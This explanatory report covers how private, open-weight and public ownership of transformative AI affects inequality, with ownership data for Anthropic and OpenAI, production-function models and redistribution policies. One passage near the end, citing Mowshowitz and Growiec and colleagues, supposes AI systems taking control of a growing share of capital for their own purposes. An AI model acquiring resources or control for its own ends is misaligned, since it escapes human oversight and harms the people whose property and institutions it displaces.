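# Mixed private, open and public ownership of transformative AI, and what it does to inequality

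## What does it mean to own AI, and when is ownership mixed?

Mixed ownership of artificial intelligence (AI) is an arrangement in which private owners, open releases and public bodies each hold a substantial part of AI capability, or of the income from it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to private models, while other developers publish models for anyone to download. Governments pay for supercomputers and occasionally for whole models, such as Spain's Alia. Legislators now have proposals to enlarge the public share. The subject matters chiefly because machines may come to do most of the work. Most households live on wages, so they would then need income from another source.

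### Why ownership matters more when wages matter less

Transformative AI means AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work, with effects as large as those of the industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky proposed the historical comparison in 2016 at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, point out that Karnofsky's test concerns outcomes, whereas the more familiar term "artificial general intelligence" concerns what the technology can do. A system could pass every test of ability and still change little for a while because there are too few chips or willing customers. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, combine the two criteria. They define transformative AI as machines that perform every economically valuable task better than people do, and they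 treat this as a plausible future that has not yet arrived.

Wages spread income widely today because the ability to work is widely spread. As Growiec and colleagues point out, everyone has exactly one brain and nobody can accumulate more. Skills differ within limits, but people can accumulate capital without limit and pass it to their children. A machine that can do a worker's job also caps the worker's pay, since an employer will not keep paying more than the machine costs. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* summarises a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which wages may settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replicate the worker, and labour's share of income approaches zero even though people keep some economic role. A tiny share of a vastly larger economy could still be a decent sum, so the prediction is mainly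 about workers' position relative to owners.

The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers. If a country produces 100 and pays 60 in wages, its capital share is 40%. Growiec and colleagues expect the share going to physical capital, above all robots and compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI), to rise toward 100% of national income. Their result depends on the assumption that the supply of AI software will grow faster than the supply of hardware to run it.

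Capital is far more concentrated than labour. Economists usually measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues cite American figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in listed companies. The coefficient would be exactly 0.9 if a tenth of the population split all the shares equally and everyone else had none. If income came to depend on shareholding as closely as it now depends on work, and the same people kept the shares, the Gini coefficient for income would rise from 0.42 toward the figure for shares.

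Part of what owners receive is rent, meaning income above what it takes to keep an asset or a firm in use, usually due to scarcity or market power. Suppose a company can cover its costs and give its investors a normal return by charging $2 to answer a batch of questions. If customers have nowhere else to go and pay $10, the other $8 is rent. Competition can remove the $8 without stopping the service, but a price below $2 would eventually stop it. Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton (also summarised by Agrawal and colleagues) find that AI's high fixed costs, network effects and data advantages all favour concentration, and rents tend to be large in concentrated markets.

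### Rights to income, to decisions and to use

Roman lawyers divided ownership into the right to use a thing, the right to what it produces, and the right to sell or destroy it. This division survives in Louisiana, where a widow may keep the use of a property and the income from it while her children hold the title.

Hart (1989), in *An economist’s perspective on the theory of the firm*, defines ownership as residual control, the right to decide whatever contract, custom and law leave open. Hansmann (2006), in *Ownership and Organizational Form*, says an owner must have both the right to control the firm and the right to take its net earnings. He sees a practical reason to keep these rights together, since people who control a firm but cannot keep its earnings have little incentive to maximise them. Nonprofits deliberately separate the two rights, so Hansmann classes them as firms without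 owners.

Owning a steel mill mostly means having the right to its income and the right to make decisions about it, since few people outside the company want to operate the furnace. Many people gain by operating AI themselves, so it makes sense to count the right to use it as a third right.

A share in a company, or equity stake, may carry a right to income, votes or both. Anthropic's 2026 stock-market filing is an unusually clear example, because it gives different classes of share different rights. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that buyers on the exchange get Class A shares, which carry income and one vote each but can never add up to more than 49.9% of the vote. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which carry the same right to income and almost no votes. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single Class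 F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters and no income. Their voting power is also protected from dilution, the fall in an owner's percentage when a company issues new shares to others. None of these shares includes free use of Anthropic's models. The shares that carry income may not pay any soon, because the company is likely to spend billions more than it takes in during its first years on the market, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026).

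An open-weight licence lets anyone download and run a model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a wide-ranging and permanent ability to apply, alter and learn from the model. The developer cannot take the copy back. But the downloader receives no dividend if the developer prospers, and has no say in whether the next model will be open too. Many licences also forbid certain applications, which is one reason the paper warns against equating open models with open-source software. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) adds that a user without data or computing power cannot build their own version, whatever the licence permits.

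Simply publishing a model's weights creates an open-access regime rather than a governed commons, a distinction that *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) draws from the political economist Elinor Ostrom. In an open-access regime, anyone may take the resource and nobody makes rules. In a governed commons, such as an irrigation district, a defined group of members makes the rules, monitors compliance and punishes violations.

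A public service lets people use AI without having to own or operate anything. Through the European Union's AI Factories, for example, governments fund supercomputers in partnership with companies and make computing time available. Someone who receives time may run programs for a while on the operator's terms, but holds no asset they can sell and gets no payment from any surplus. They influence decisions through elections, slowly and along with all other voters. Hansmann likens democratic governments to consumer cooperatives, in which the customers own the firm. The analogy seems apt for control, though a citizen has no separate vote on the computing service and cannot withdraw their part of the capital. Such a service is a public option when it exists alongside private ones and people may choose or decline it.

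Because these rights can be held separately, spreading one need not spread the others. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point by distinguishing four meanings of its title: wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, wider distribution of its profits, and wider influence over its governance. These goals can conflict. For example, a public with real power over AI might vote to restrict access to a dangerous model. People can also benefit from a system without using it. In the paper's example, a few specialists operate a drug-discovery system under controls, because others could use it to design toxins, but the medicines go to anyone who needs them.

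### What there is to own

AI is a stack of assets with different owners at each layer. Compute is the physical base. Above it are data (the text, images and records from which models learn), trained models, and applications (products that use a model, such as a coding assistant or a tool for summarising medical records). *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025) treats compute, data and models as the core. Garrido-Merchán adds energy, and the knowledge and tests people use to evaluate models.

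The layers differ most in how easily people can share them. Copying a model or a dataset takes nothing from the original holder, but a chip that is busy with one person's work is unavailable for another's. Garrido-Merchán notes that someone must still host, document and curate what is shared, and that this labour is scarce. Even when a large model is free, anyone who wants to run it must own or rent machines. Companies can profit from that need. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* describes firms that open part of their technology while keeping control of "chokepoints" from which they draw value. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) proposes shared public capacity for running open models, so that researchers can work with them without paying for their own hardware.

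Sieker and colleagues grade projects on a six-level "gradient of publicness" that considers access and purpose as well as legal title, so even software from Meta is included at the bottom. At the top, a project's level depends on which layers are public. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo model is fully open source, but it sits at the fifth level because it relies on commercial computing. Alia reaches the sixth, with public data, a public model and public machines. For questions about income, it is more useful to define public AI narrowly, as models, computing power or services that a public body owns or runs for general use.

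### Mixtures between suppliers and within a company

Public ownership means that a government or another public body holds an asset on behalf of citizens. The word "public" has a different meaning in "publicly traded" and "publicly released". Anyone with money may buy shares in a publicly traded company, but those shares are private property. A publicly released model may come from a private firm.

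Ownership can be mixed between suppliers or within one company. When it is mixed between suppliers, users can choose among private, open and public models. Bateman and colleagues expected open and closed models to continue to coexist in a "hybrid ecosystem", which is this kind of mixture without a public model. When ownership is mixed within one company, different kinds of owner hold stakes in it. The simplest example would be a public wealth fund with shares in a private AI developer. A public wealth fund holds assets for all citizens, and is called a sovereign wealth fund when a state owns it.

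OpenAI's ownership is already mixed, though between a charity and private investors. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a nonprofit foundation held 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the entire board when the company completed its restructuring in October 2025. Microsoft held about 27%. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft also had a contractual right to use OpenAI's technology through 2032. Microsoft was thus entitled to slightly more of the income than the foundation but could not choose the directors.

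The two sorts of mixture affect citizens through different channels and can work against each other, because a public shareholder profits from high prices and an open or public competitor lowers them. Suppose a company collects $100 billion a year in rent and pays it all out to shareholders, including a public fund that owns a fifth and so receives $20 billion. Then an open model of equal quality appears, and the company has to cut its prices until the rent is $40 billion. Customers save $60 billion a year, and the fund's income drops to $8 billion. Whether the typical citizen is better off depends on who the customers are and how the fund distributes its money.

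### Two hypotheses

Inequality under mixed ownership may not fall between the levels that the unmixed regimes would produce, in which private owners hold all AI capability, developers release all of it, or public bodies hold all of it. If a mixed economy were a weighted average of these regimes, a country could choose its level of inequality by choosing the weights. But the kinds of ownership can affect each other, as in the example above, where the arrival of one kind of stake changed the value of another. Ownership can also differ between layers, and an economy with free models and a handful of private chip owners might end up about as unequal as one with no free models. A mixture that was more unequal than all three unmixed regimes, or less unequal than all three, would show that mixing doesn't always produce an intermediate outcome.

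The other hypothesis is that mixtures do not last. A mixture is unstable if its shares drift or are pushed toward one kind of owner. New share issues can dilute a public stake, and a later government can sell it. A developer that gives its models away this year may stop next year. If the hypothesis is right, any intermediate level of inequality is temporary, and the more important question is which kind of owner the mixture moves toward.

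No established body of work studies the private, open and public stakes together. Garrido-Merchán observes that the governance literature thinks mostly in terms of markets and states, and that researchers usually study data cooperatives, public computing and open models separately, each in the vocabulary of its own subfield. Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond Private or Public*, compare open with closed development and propose public-private partnerships, but they focus more on access and efficiency than on who receives the income. Growiec and colleagues survey redistributive policies, including universal basic capital, which would give everyone a share of capital and its income rather than only a cash transfer, but they deliberately leave market structure unspecified. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025), in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, list income distribution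 and decision-making power as separate items among nine "Grand Challenges". *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that the distribution of ownership, data rights and access changes the value of an otherwise identical technical system, but it does not choose among ways of arranging them. Answering the question therefore requires combining research on each kind of stake and working out how the stakes interact.

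## Who owns AI capability at the end of 2026?

Private companies own most of the world's AI capability, and a few large technology companies own substantial stakes in the other companies. The evidence is uneven. Anthropic had to disclose its main shareholders and contracts when it listed on the stock market in November 2026, but OpenAI, which is unlisted, publishes only a few ownership percentages. Figures for chips, open-weight models and public projects are older or less precise.

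### Anthropic's shareholders

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The public offering raised about $93.5 billion at $83 a share, as Anthropic (2026) announced the next day, and seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale. The offering was the largest stock-market debut on record, but public investors bought only about 8% of the company.

Press reports of Anthropic's value differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, partly because they count different shares. The widely quoted $1.5 trillion is a "fully diluted" figure, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). It includes shares that would be created if holders exercised their options and converted their notes. At the IPO price of $83, the shares already issued were worth about $1.1 trillion. They closed the first day at $97, which valued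 the company at $1.3 trillion according to Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026), and fell to $88.91 a day later.

Anthropic's largest outside owners are two of its competitors, Amazon and Google. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%. The two companies paid about $51 billion for holdings worth about $308 billion at the offer price. Amazon also has notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if they all converted, but a cap it chose not to waive prevents this for now.

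Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders has about $20 billion in shares, according to *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Together they own roughly an eighth of the company. They have pledged 80% of their shares to philanthropy, but the pledges are not legally binding. More than 400 venture investors have also bought shares, and no venture firm owns more than 5%.

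The special share held by Anthropic's founders gives them a majority of the general vote, but that vote fills only three of the seven board seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees appoint their own successors, elects the other four directors (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026).

### OpenAI, xAI and Google

OpenAI raised $15 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation in November 2026, according to a CNBC report cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). In June, the company had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing but had not settled on a date, Mawson reported at the time in *OpenAI’s trillion-dollar question* (2026).

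Microsoft still reported owning about 27% of OpenAI at the end of March 2026, according to om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026). The nonprofit foundation's stake was worth $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, and it had rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares, according to a tax filing obtained by The New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). If the foundation still had the 26% it held after the 2025 restructuring, its stake would be worth $325 billion at the November 2026 valuation. The percentage may have changed, since the November round alone would reduce a 26% holding by about a third of a percentage point.

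Microsoft also earns money from OpenAI as a business partner. As of June 2026, a revenue-sharing agreement entitled it to a fifth of OpenAI's revenue, according to Mawson. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to 30 September, about 11% of Microsoft's total (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). Microsoft can use OpenAI's technology through 2032, including artificial general intelligence once an independent panel has verified it (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*). That clause could matter a great deal if OpenAI were the first to build transformative AI.

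xAI, the developer of the Grok models, no longer has a share price of its own. Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought it in February 2026 and joined the stock market that June. SpaceX raised $75 billion at a valuation of $1.765 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, but that price also covers rockets and satellite internet. Google's AI is similarly hard to value separately. It belongs to Alphabet, whose total market value first passed $4 trillion in January 2026 and also reflects search and advertising. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, have just over half of Alphabet's votes because their shares carry ten votes each.

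Some of these companies own parts of their competitors. Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Google's Gemini. Microsoft has stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. In its prospectus, Anthropic acknowledges that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". If a customer leaves Gemini for Claude, Alphabet's shareholders recover part of the lost profit through Google's stake in Anthropic. Competition between developers therefore spreads income among fewer people than it would if the developers had separate owners.

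### The owners of the machines

Anthropic rents much of its compute from its shareholders. According to Lichtenberg, it has promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, however much capacity it uses. The two companies also keep a fee when customers buy Claude through their cloud services. Between January and September 2026, about 44% of Anthropic's revenue came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023.

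The owners of the machines can therefore profit even if Anthropic never pays a dividend. Zinner puts the company's total commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Chip suppliers have also become shareholders. Broadcom, for example, supplies computing equipment to Anthropic, has offered to help finance the rent, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares in November.

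Estimates of who owns the world's total compute are much weaker. In 2025, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues assembled a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers, in which companies' share of total computing performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell below 20%. About three-quarters of the performance was in the United States and 15% in China. However, the dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of global capacity, and companies have built a great deal since, so the direction of change seems more reliable than the exact percentages.

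### Who pays for open-weight models?

Anyone may copy an open-weight model, so ownership is better judged by who paid to train it, and that money has mostly been private. Chinese companies released most of the strongest open-weight models during 2025. DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which finances it. Alibaba funds its Qwen models from its large retail and cloud business and has also invested in Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi. Some of the funding is public. Zhipu raised money from Chinese city governments as well as venture investors before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026.

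American companies also publish open-weight models. OpenAI released two in August 2025, and Nvidia, which sells the chips people need to run such models, publishes the Nemotron series. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI releases training data and code along with its models' weights.

Developers rarely disclose the full cost of an open-weight model. DeepSeek's technical report put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, but that figure excluded earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips.

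Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models by counting the months between the best closed model reaching a given level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed by about three months on average, using an index that combines many benchmarks. In late 2024, it had estimated a gap of about a year.

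The October 2025 estimate predates every model released in 2026, so it is a poor guide to the exact gap today. It also probably understates the gap, because developers can tune models to do well on familiar benchmarks and the comparison leaves out closed models that companies use internally before release. Still, if open models are only months behind, they hold a real share of capability, whatever their effect on prices and profits.

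### Public models and public computing

Several governments own AI models or the machines to train them, but at a far smaller scale. Switzerland's Apertus is among the most complete examples. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025 with open code and documented training data. The largest version has 70 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as DeepSeek's V3.

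Spain trains its Alia models at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. Singapore pays for SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages. In November 2025 its developers released a version built on Alibaba's Qwen, which shows that a public project can depend on a private company's open release. Britain and India have concentrated on providing computing power to researchers and start-ups.

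The table gives the sums that these governments or institutions announced, converted at roughly the exchange rates of the time.

| Country | What the money is for | Announced sum | In US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Swiss AI Initiative, which built Apertus (computing time is extra) | 20 million francs | about $25 million |
| Singapore | National language-model programme, 2023 | S$70 million | about $50 million |
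| Spain and partner countries | AI Factory at Barcelona, 2024 | almost €200 million | about $210 million |
| United Kingdom | Isambard-AI supercomputer, 2023 | £225 million | about $280 million |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, 2024, over five years | 103.7 billion rupees | about $1.25 billion |

These five programmes total less than $2 billion, much of it spread over several years. By Zinner's account, Anthropic alone had contracts requiring it to pay about $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026. The comparison is imperfect because a company's spending includes the cost of serving paying customers and the public figures don't all cover the same things, but no plausible correction would close a gap this large.

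The European Union has larger plans. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large computing centres that governments and companies would finance together. If the money is spent as planned, Europe would have much more public compute, but companies would own part of each centre.

Budgets for public AI are also poorly documented. Universities and supercomputing centres often supply staff and machine time without charging the project, so the full cost of a model like Apertus is higher than its grant. Alia's cost is similarly hard to isolate because the centre in Barcelona serves many other users.

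### Public money in private companies

Governments also own parts of the private layer. The clearest American case is Intel. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take 433.3 million new Intel shares, about 9.9% of the company, at $20.47 each. It paid the $8.9 billion with grants that Intel had been awarded but not yet received, mostly under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories. By early 2026 Intel's share price had roughly doubled.

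The government's stake in Intel gives it a claim on income but very little control. The government has no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors, with limited exceptions. It can also buy another 5% of the company, but only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its manufacturing business. Intel makes a small share of the chips used for AI, so the investment is more a stake in American chip manufacturing than in AI capability.

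Foreign governments have invested in the leading AI developers through state funds. GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026, and the Qatar Investment Authority had joined an earlier one. MGX, a state-backed fund in Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. None of these funds appears among Anthropic's largest holders, and they seldom publish the size of individual private stakes. Through them, residents of Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi still have a collective claim on American AI companies that most Americans lack.

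Public pension funds hold AI shares mainly because they buy a little of almost every large company. A fund that tracks the American stock market automatically owns Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. A few have also invested directly, including Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, which took part in a 2025 Anthropic funding round. Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, which despite its name is a national savings fund built on oil revenue, owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares on average. If it holds that proportion of Amazon and Alphabet, their stakes give it an indirect interest of about 0.4% in Anthropic, worth between $4 billion and $5 billion at the offer price.

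No consolidated account shows how much of the AI industry belongs to pension funds. They often invest in private companies through venture funds, and their reports may list only the venture fund and not the companies it holds. Their holdings are public only in a limited sense, because a teachers' pension fund exists to pay retired teachers, not citizens in general.

### The households behind the shares

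Households own most of the remaining shares, either directly or through investment funds and retirement accounts. The Federal Reserve's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances found that 58% of American families owned shares, counting indirect holdings, but only 21% owned any directly. Ownership rises steeply with income. About a third of families in the bottom half held shares, compared with 95% in the top tenth.

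Those percentages make ownership look broader than it is, because many families own very little. A separate Federal Reserve series, the Distributional Financial Accounts, tracks holdings by value. In mid-2025 the wealthiest 1% of households held about half of all household-owned company shares and mutual funds, the wealthiest 10% held about 87%, and the bottom half held about 1%. These figures exclude most workplace pensions, so they somewhat overstate how concentrated stock ownership is overall. They also cover shares in general, and stakes in unlisted companies such as OpenAI are probably even more concentrated, because American law largely restricts such investments to institutions and wealthy individuals.

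If AI companies paid American households an extra $100 billion in dividends, divided in these proportions, the average household in the top 1% would receive nearly $40,000 and the average household in the bottom half about $15.

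## How does ownership decide inequality once machines do most of the work?

If wages shrink and returns to capital grow, inequality can rise even if nobody buys or sells a share. How far it rises depends on which kinds of capital earn the income and who owns them.

### A model of machines and instructions

Growiec and colleagues describe an economy that needs two inputs. Physical capital is all the machinery that acts on the world, including robots and compute. Cognitive input is the instructions that operate the machinery, which can come from people or AI software. Neither input is much use alone, since software needs a chip to run on and a data centre without software produces nothing.

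They illustrate this with a standard production function:

Y = [αK^θ + (1 − α)S^θ]^(1/θ)

Here Y is output, K is physical capital and S is cognitive input. The number α sets the weight of capital, and θ sets how easily one input can replace the other. Growiec and colleagues assume that θ is negative, so the scarcer input takes a growing share of income as the other becomes plentiful. Capital's share is α(K/Y)^θ if buyers pay for each unit of an input what the last unit adds to output, as they would under perfect competition.

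With α = 0.5 and θ = −1, the function simplifies to Y = 2KS/(K + S), and capital's share becomes S/(K + S). Suppose the economy starts with one unit of each input. Output is 1, and capital and cognitive work each earn half. If software then raises cognitive input from 1 to 9 while capital stays at 1, output rises to 1.8 and capital's share rises from 50% to 90%.

Capital's income more than triples in this example, from 0.5 to 1.62. All nine units of cognitive input together earn 0.18, less than the single unit earned before. Cognitive work has become so plentiful that the price of a unit has dropped by 96%. More software would add little, because output can't exceed 2 until somebody builds more machines.

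To calculate inequality from income shares, Growiec and colleagues measure how unevenly people own each input (the variance of its logarithm), multiply that by the square of the input's income share, and add the results. Further terms account for overlap between the owners. Suppose the variance is 1 for skills and 4 for capital, with no overlap beyond chance. When capital earns half of income, total inequality is 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.25. When capital earns 90%, it is 3.25, although everyone owns what they owned before.

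Because the shares are squared, a mixture of income sources can be more equal than either source alone. An economy that paid only for skills would score 1 and one that paid only for capital would score 4, but one in which capital earned 20% of income would score 0.8. Mixing helps because some people who lack capital have valuable skills, and vice versa. Growiec and colleagues expect that in practice people who have more of one income source will tend to have more of the others, with an especially strong overlap between owners of physical capital and owners of AI. The stronger the overlap, the less mixing reduces inequality.

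### Does the income go to software or hardware?

The answer differs across their three main scenarios. In one, AI remains a tool that people still have to direct. Software earns a growing share of income for a while, but eventually becomes so abundant relative to human judgment that its share falls toward zero. Workers and owners of physical capital then divide the income, and inequality moves back toward its earlier level.

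In another scenario, AI fully automates some essential tasks but not others. Workers move into the tasks machines cannot do, and their pay rises because they are scarce there. Output rises much more than in the tool scenario, and inequality may stay high for longer, but software's share again ends near zero.

In the third scenario, transformative AI, people are no longer essential to any task, so physical capital becomes the only bottleneck. Its share of income approaches 100%, while the shares of wages and software approach zero. Growiec and colleagues allow for an earlier period in which AI's share soars, enriching software owners, before hardware runs short. Inequality could then temporarily exceed its final level, because even fewer people own frontier software than own capital. How far it exceeds that level depends partly on how much existing machinery AI can operate.

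This result requires cognitive input to outgrow capital without limit. If companies in the worked example also built machines until there were nine units of capital, capital's share would fall back to 50%. If people supplied one of the nine units of cognitive input, software would then earn about 44% of income. The paper isn't entirely consistent on this point, because its baseline assumes that capital and cognitive input grow at the same rate in the long run. Under that assumption, the example function would hold capital's share steady at some level below 100%.

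Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar conclusion using his model in which the cost of compute caps wages. He separates "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy, from "supplementary" work, such as arts and crafts, which the economy can grow without expanding. AI eventually takes part in all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work to themselves. Average wages are higher than before AI, but nearly all income goes to the owners of compute.

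Restrepo's limit could be a long way off. He puts the capacity of a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, and he cites a 2023 estimate of about 10^21 for all the world's computers. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains would have about 80,000 times the capacity of those computers. The world has added many chips since 2023, and nobody knows how well brains and chips compare. Still, judging by these figures, labour could keep a substantial share for some time after AI can do all work.

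### Software owners with pricing power

Both models leave out the possibility that a company with the best AI could limit supply and charge more. Restrepo assumes competitive markets and treats AI as a recipe for turning compute into work, so nobody in his model earns rent from owning the recipe. Growiec and colleagues leave markups unspecified and assume that each input is paid roughly in line with its contribution.

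In the worked example, people supply one unit of cognitive input, AI can supply up to eight more of the same quality at negligible running cost, and capital is fixed at one. Many competing suppliers would sell all eight AI units, while a single supplier would sell only two.

| | Before AI | Competing AI suppliers | Single AI supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's cognitive input | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Output | 1.00 | 1.80 | 1.50 |
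| Income of physical capital | 0.50 (50%) | 1.62 (90%) | 1.125 (75%) |
| Wages | 0.50 (50%) | 0.02 (1%) | 0.125 (8%) |
| Income of AI software | 0 | 0.16 (9%) | 0.25 (17%) |

The single supplier raises its income from 0.16 to 0.25 by holding back three-quarters of its product. Hardware owners lose the most. Workers are better off than under competition, because the supplier keeps up the price of cognitive work, which workers also sell. Physical capital still gets three-quarters of income, so market power here weakens the result of Growiec and colleagues but doesn't overturn it.

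Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, find the same pattern in a fuller model. Their monopolist charges more for AI and deploys less of it, so fewer workers lose their old tasks and the wages of those who compete with AI fall less. Total output is also lower, which leaves less to redistribute. At first the monopolist's profit is too small to compensate those workers, so the government would also have to tax the people who build AI, whose wages are rising. As AI becomes more productive, the profit grows until a tax on it alone would be enough. But the companies in this model build AI with labour rather than compute, so it can't show how hardware and software owners would divide the income.

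History offers some support for the view that hardware owners will capture much of the profit from AI. Trammell and Patel note in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that most of the profit from a new technology has usually gone to the owners of things that complement it. Railways, for example, benefited people who traded goods by rail more than the railways' own shareholders. Anthropic's huge commitments to pay for compute would fit this pattern. But investors valued the company at more than $1 trillion when it listed, so they evidently expect it to make large profits even after paying for compute.

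A company that owned both layers in the example, the AI and all the hardware, would deploy all eight units, because it would gain more on the machines than it lost on the software. Output would return to 1.8, and the company would receive 99% of it. Alphabet is closest to this position today, with its own chips, data centres and models as well as its stake in Anthropic. Its shareholders do not need to predict which layer will earn more. A public fund that held shares only in a developer with rented machines would take much more risk.

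### Why capital might stop correcting itself

The models discussed so far take the distribution of capital as given. Trammell and Patel argue that it would become steadily more unequal. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim, in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save a larger share of their income and earn higher returns on their savings.

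They think Piketty was wrong about the past because the accumulation of capital limited the inequality it could cause. When capital owners bought more machines, they needed more workers to run them, so the return on each machine fell and wages rose. Capital's share of income in rich countries therefore stayed between about 20% and 40%. Machines that can replace workers would remove this limit, because even a thousandth robot is useful if it doesn't need a person to operate it.

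Share ownership in the United States is already very unequal, with a Gini coefficient above 0.9. Homes are spread more widely and make up about half of the wealth of the poorest half of Americans. But Trammell and Patel doubt that automation would make an ordinary house much more valuable, so they expect the more concentrated kinds of wealth to grow fastest.

If everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return once machines did most of the work, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at 0.95 (an illustration, not an estimate). The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep rising beyond such a level, because the rich would probably keep saving more and would have better access to unlisted companies. The unlisted share of American corporate capital has already grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

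Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share may rise but doubts that it will reach 100%. People build new machines only if the return covers the machines' loss of value and compensates investors for waiting. Rapid progress makes AI hardware obsolete quickly. If it loses 30% of its value a year and savers want another 3%, each additional machine must earn 33% a year, no matter how many machines already exist. If new machines would earn less, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital earning 60%, 70% or 80% of income. This seems a sound objection to the 100% limit, but it is much less reassuring about inequality, because an economy in which capital earned 70% of income would still be far more unequal than today's.

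Another reply is that people will always pay for human performers, carers and cooks. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026), Trammell shows that even a mild preference for human work could in theory push labour's share toward 100%, since machine-made goods can become so abundant that nobody wants more of them, while the number of people stays fixed. But he expects inventors to keep finding new things for machines to make, and he notes that time spent at a concert can't be spent on those new things. Arts, entertainment and recreation currently make up 1.1% of American output, and wages in the sector less than 0.6%. He concludes that the taste for human work will probably slow the fall in labour's share without reversing it.

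The economist Tyler Cowen argues in Marginal Revolution's *Taxation in a strong AI world* (2026) that capital cannot keep all the gains. An owner who produced everything and sold nothing would make no profit, he reasons, so prices have to fall until other people can buy. Cowen is surely right that cheap goods raise living standards, which is a good reason not to equate a falling labour share with poverty. His argument is weaker when applied to shares of income, because owners can sell to one another or use what they produce to build more machines, and neither requires customers who live on wages.

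In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz says the conclusion obviously follows if people remain the main owners of capital and governments keep enforcing property rights, but he sees little reason to expect either once AI systems are far more capable than people. Growiec and colleagues also consider an economy in which AI controls a growing share of capital for its own purposes. Inequality among people might then be fairly low, even as their combined share of capital shrank. Every proposal for sharing ownership assumes that AI will not take control of capital in this way.

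### Taxing capital or sharing it

If most income goes to the owners of capital, a government can spread it by taxing them or by changing who owns the capital. Growiec and colleagues compare the main proposals in their framework, assuming the government pays out any tax revenue equally as a universal basic income. The table shows their long-run results for transformative AI.

| Policy | Inequality in what people own | Inequality in income |
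|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Lower | Lower |
| Tax on capital or compute | Unchanged | Lower |
| Permits to build compute and robots | Unchanged | Lower |
| Tax on energy or land | Unchanged | Somewhat lower |
| Tax on consumption | Unchanged | Somewhat lower |
| Tax on the use of AI software (a "token tax") | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The last row follows from the prediction that software's income share will vanish. In the short run, a token tax might reduce inequality more than a capital tax, because so few people own the software. If software owners kept their pricing power, the token tax could remain useful for much longer than the table suggests.

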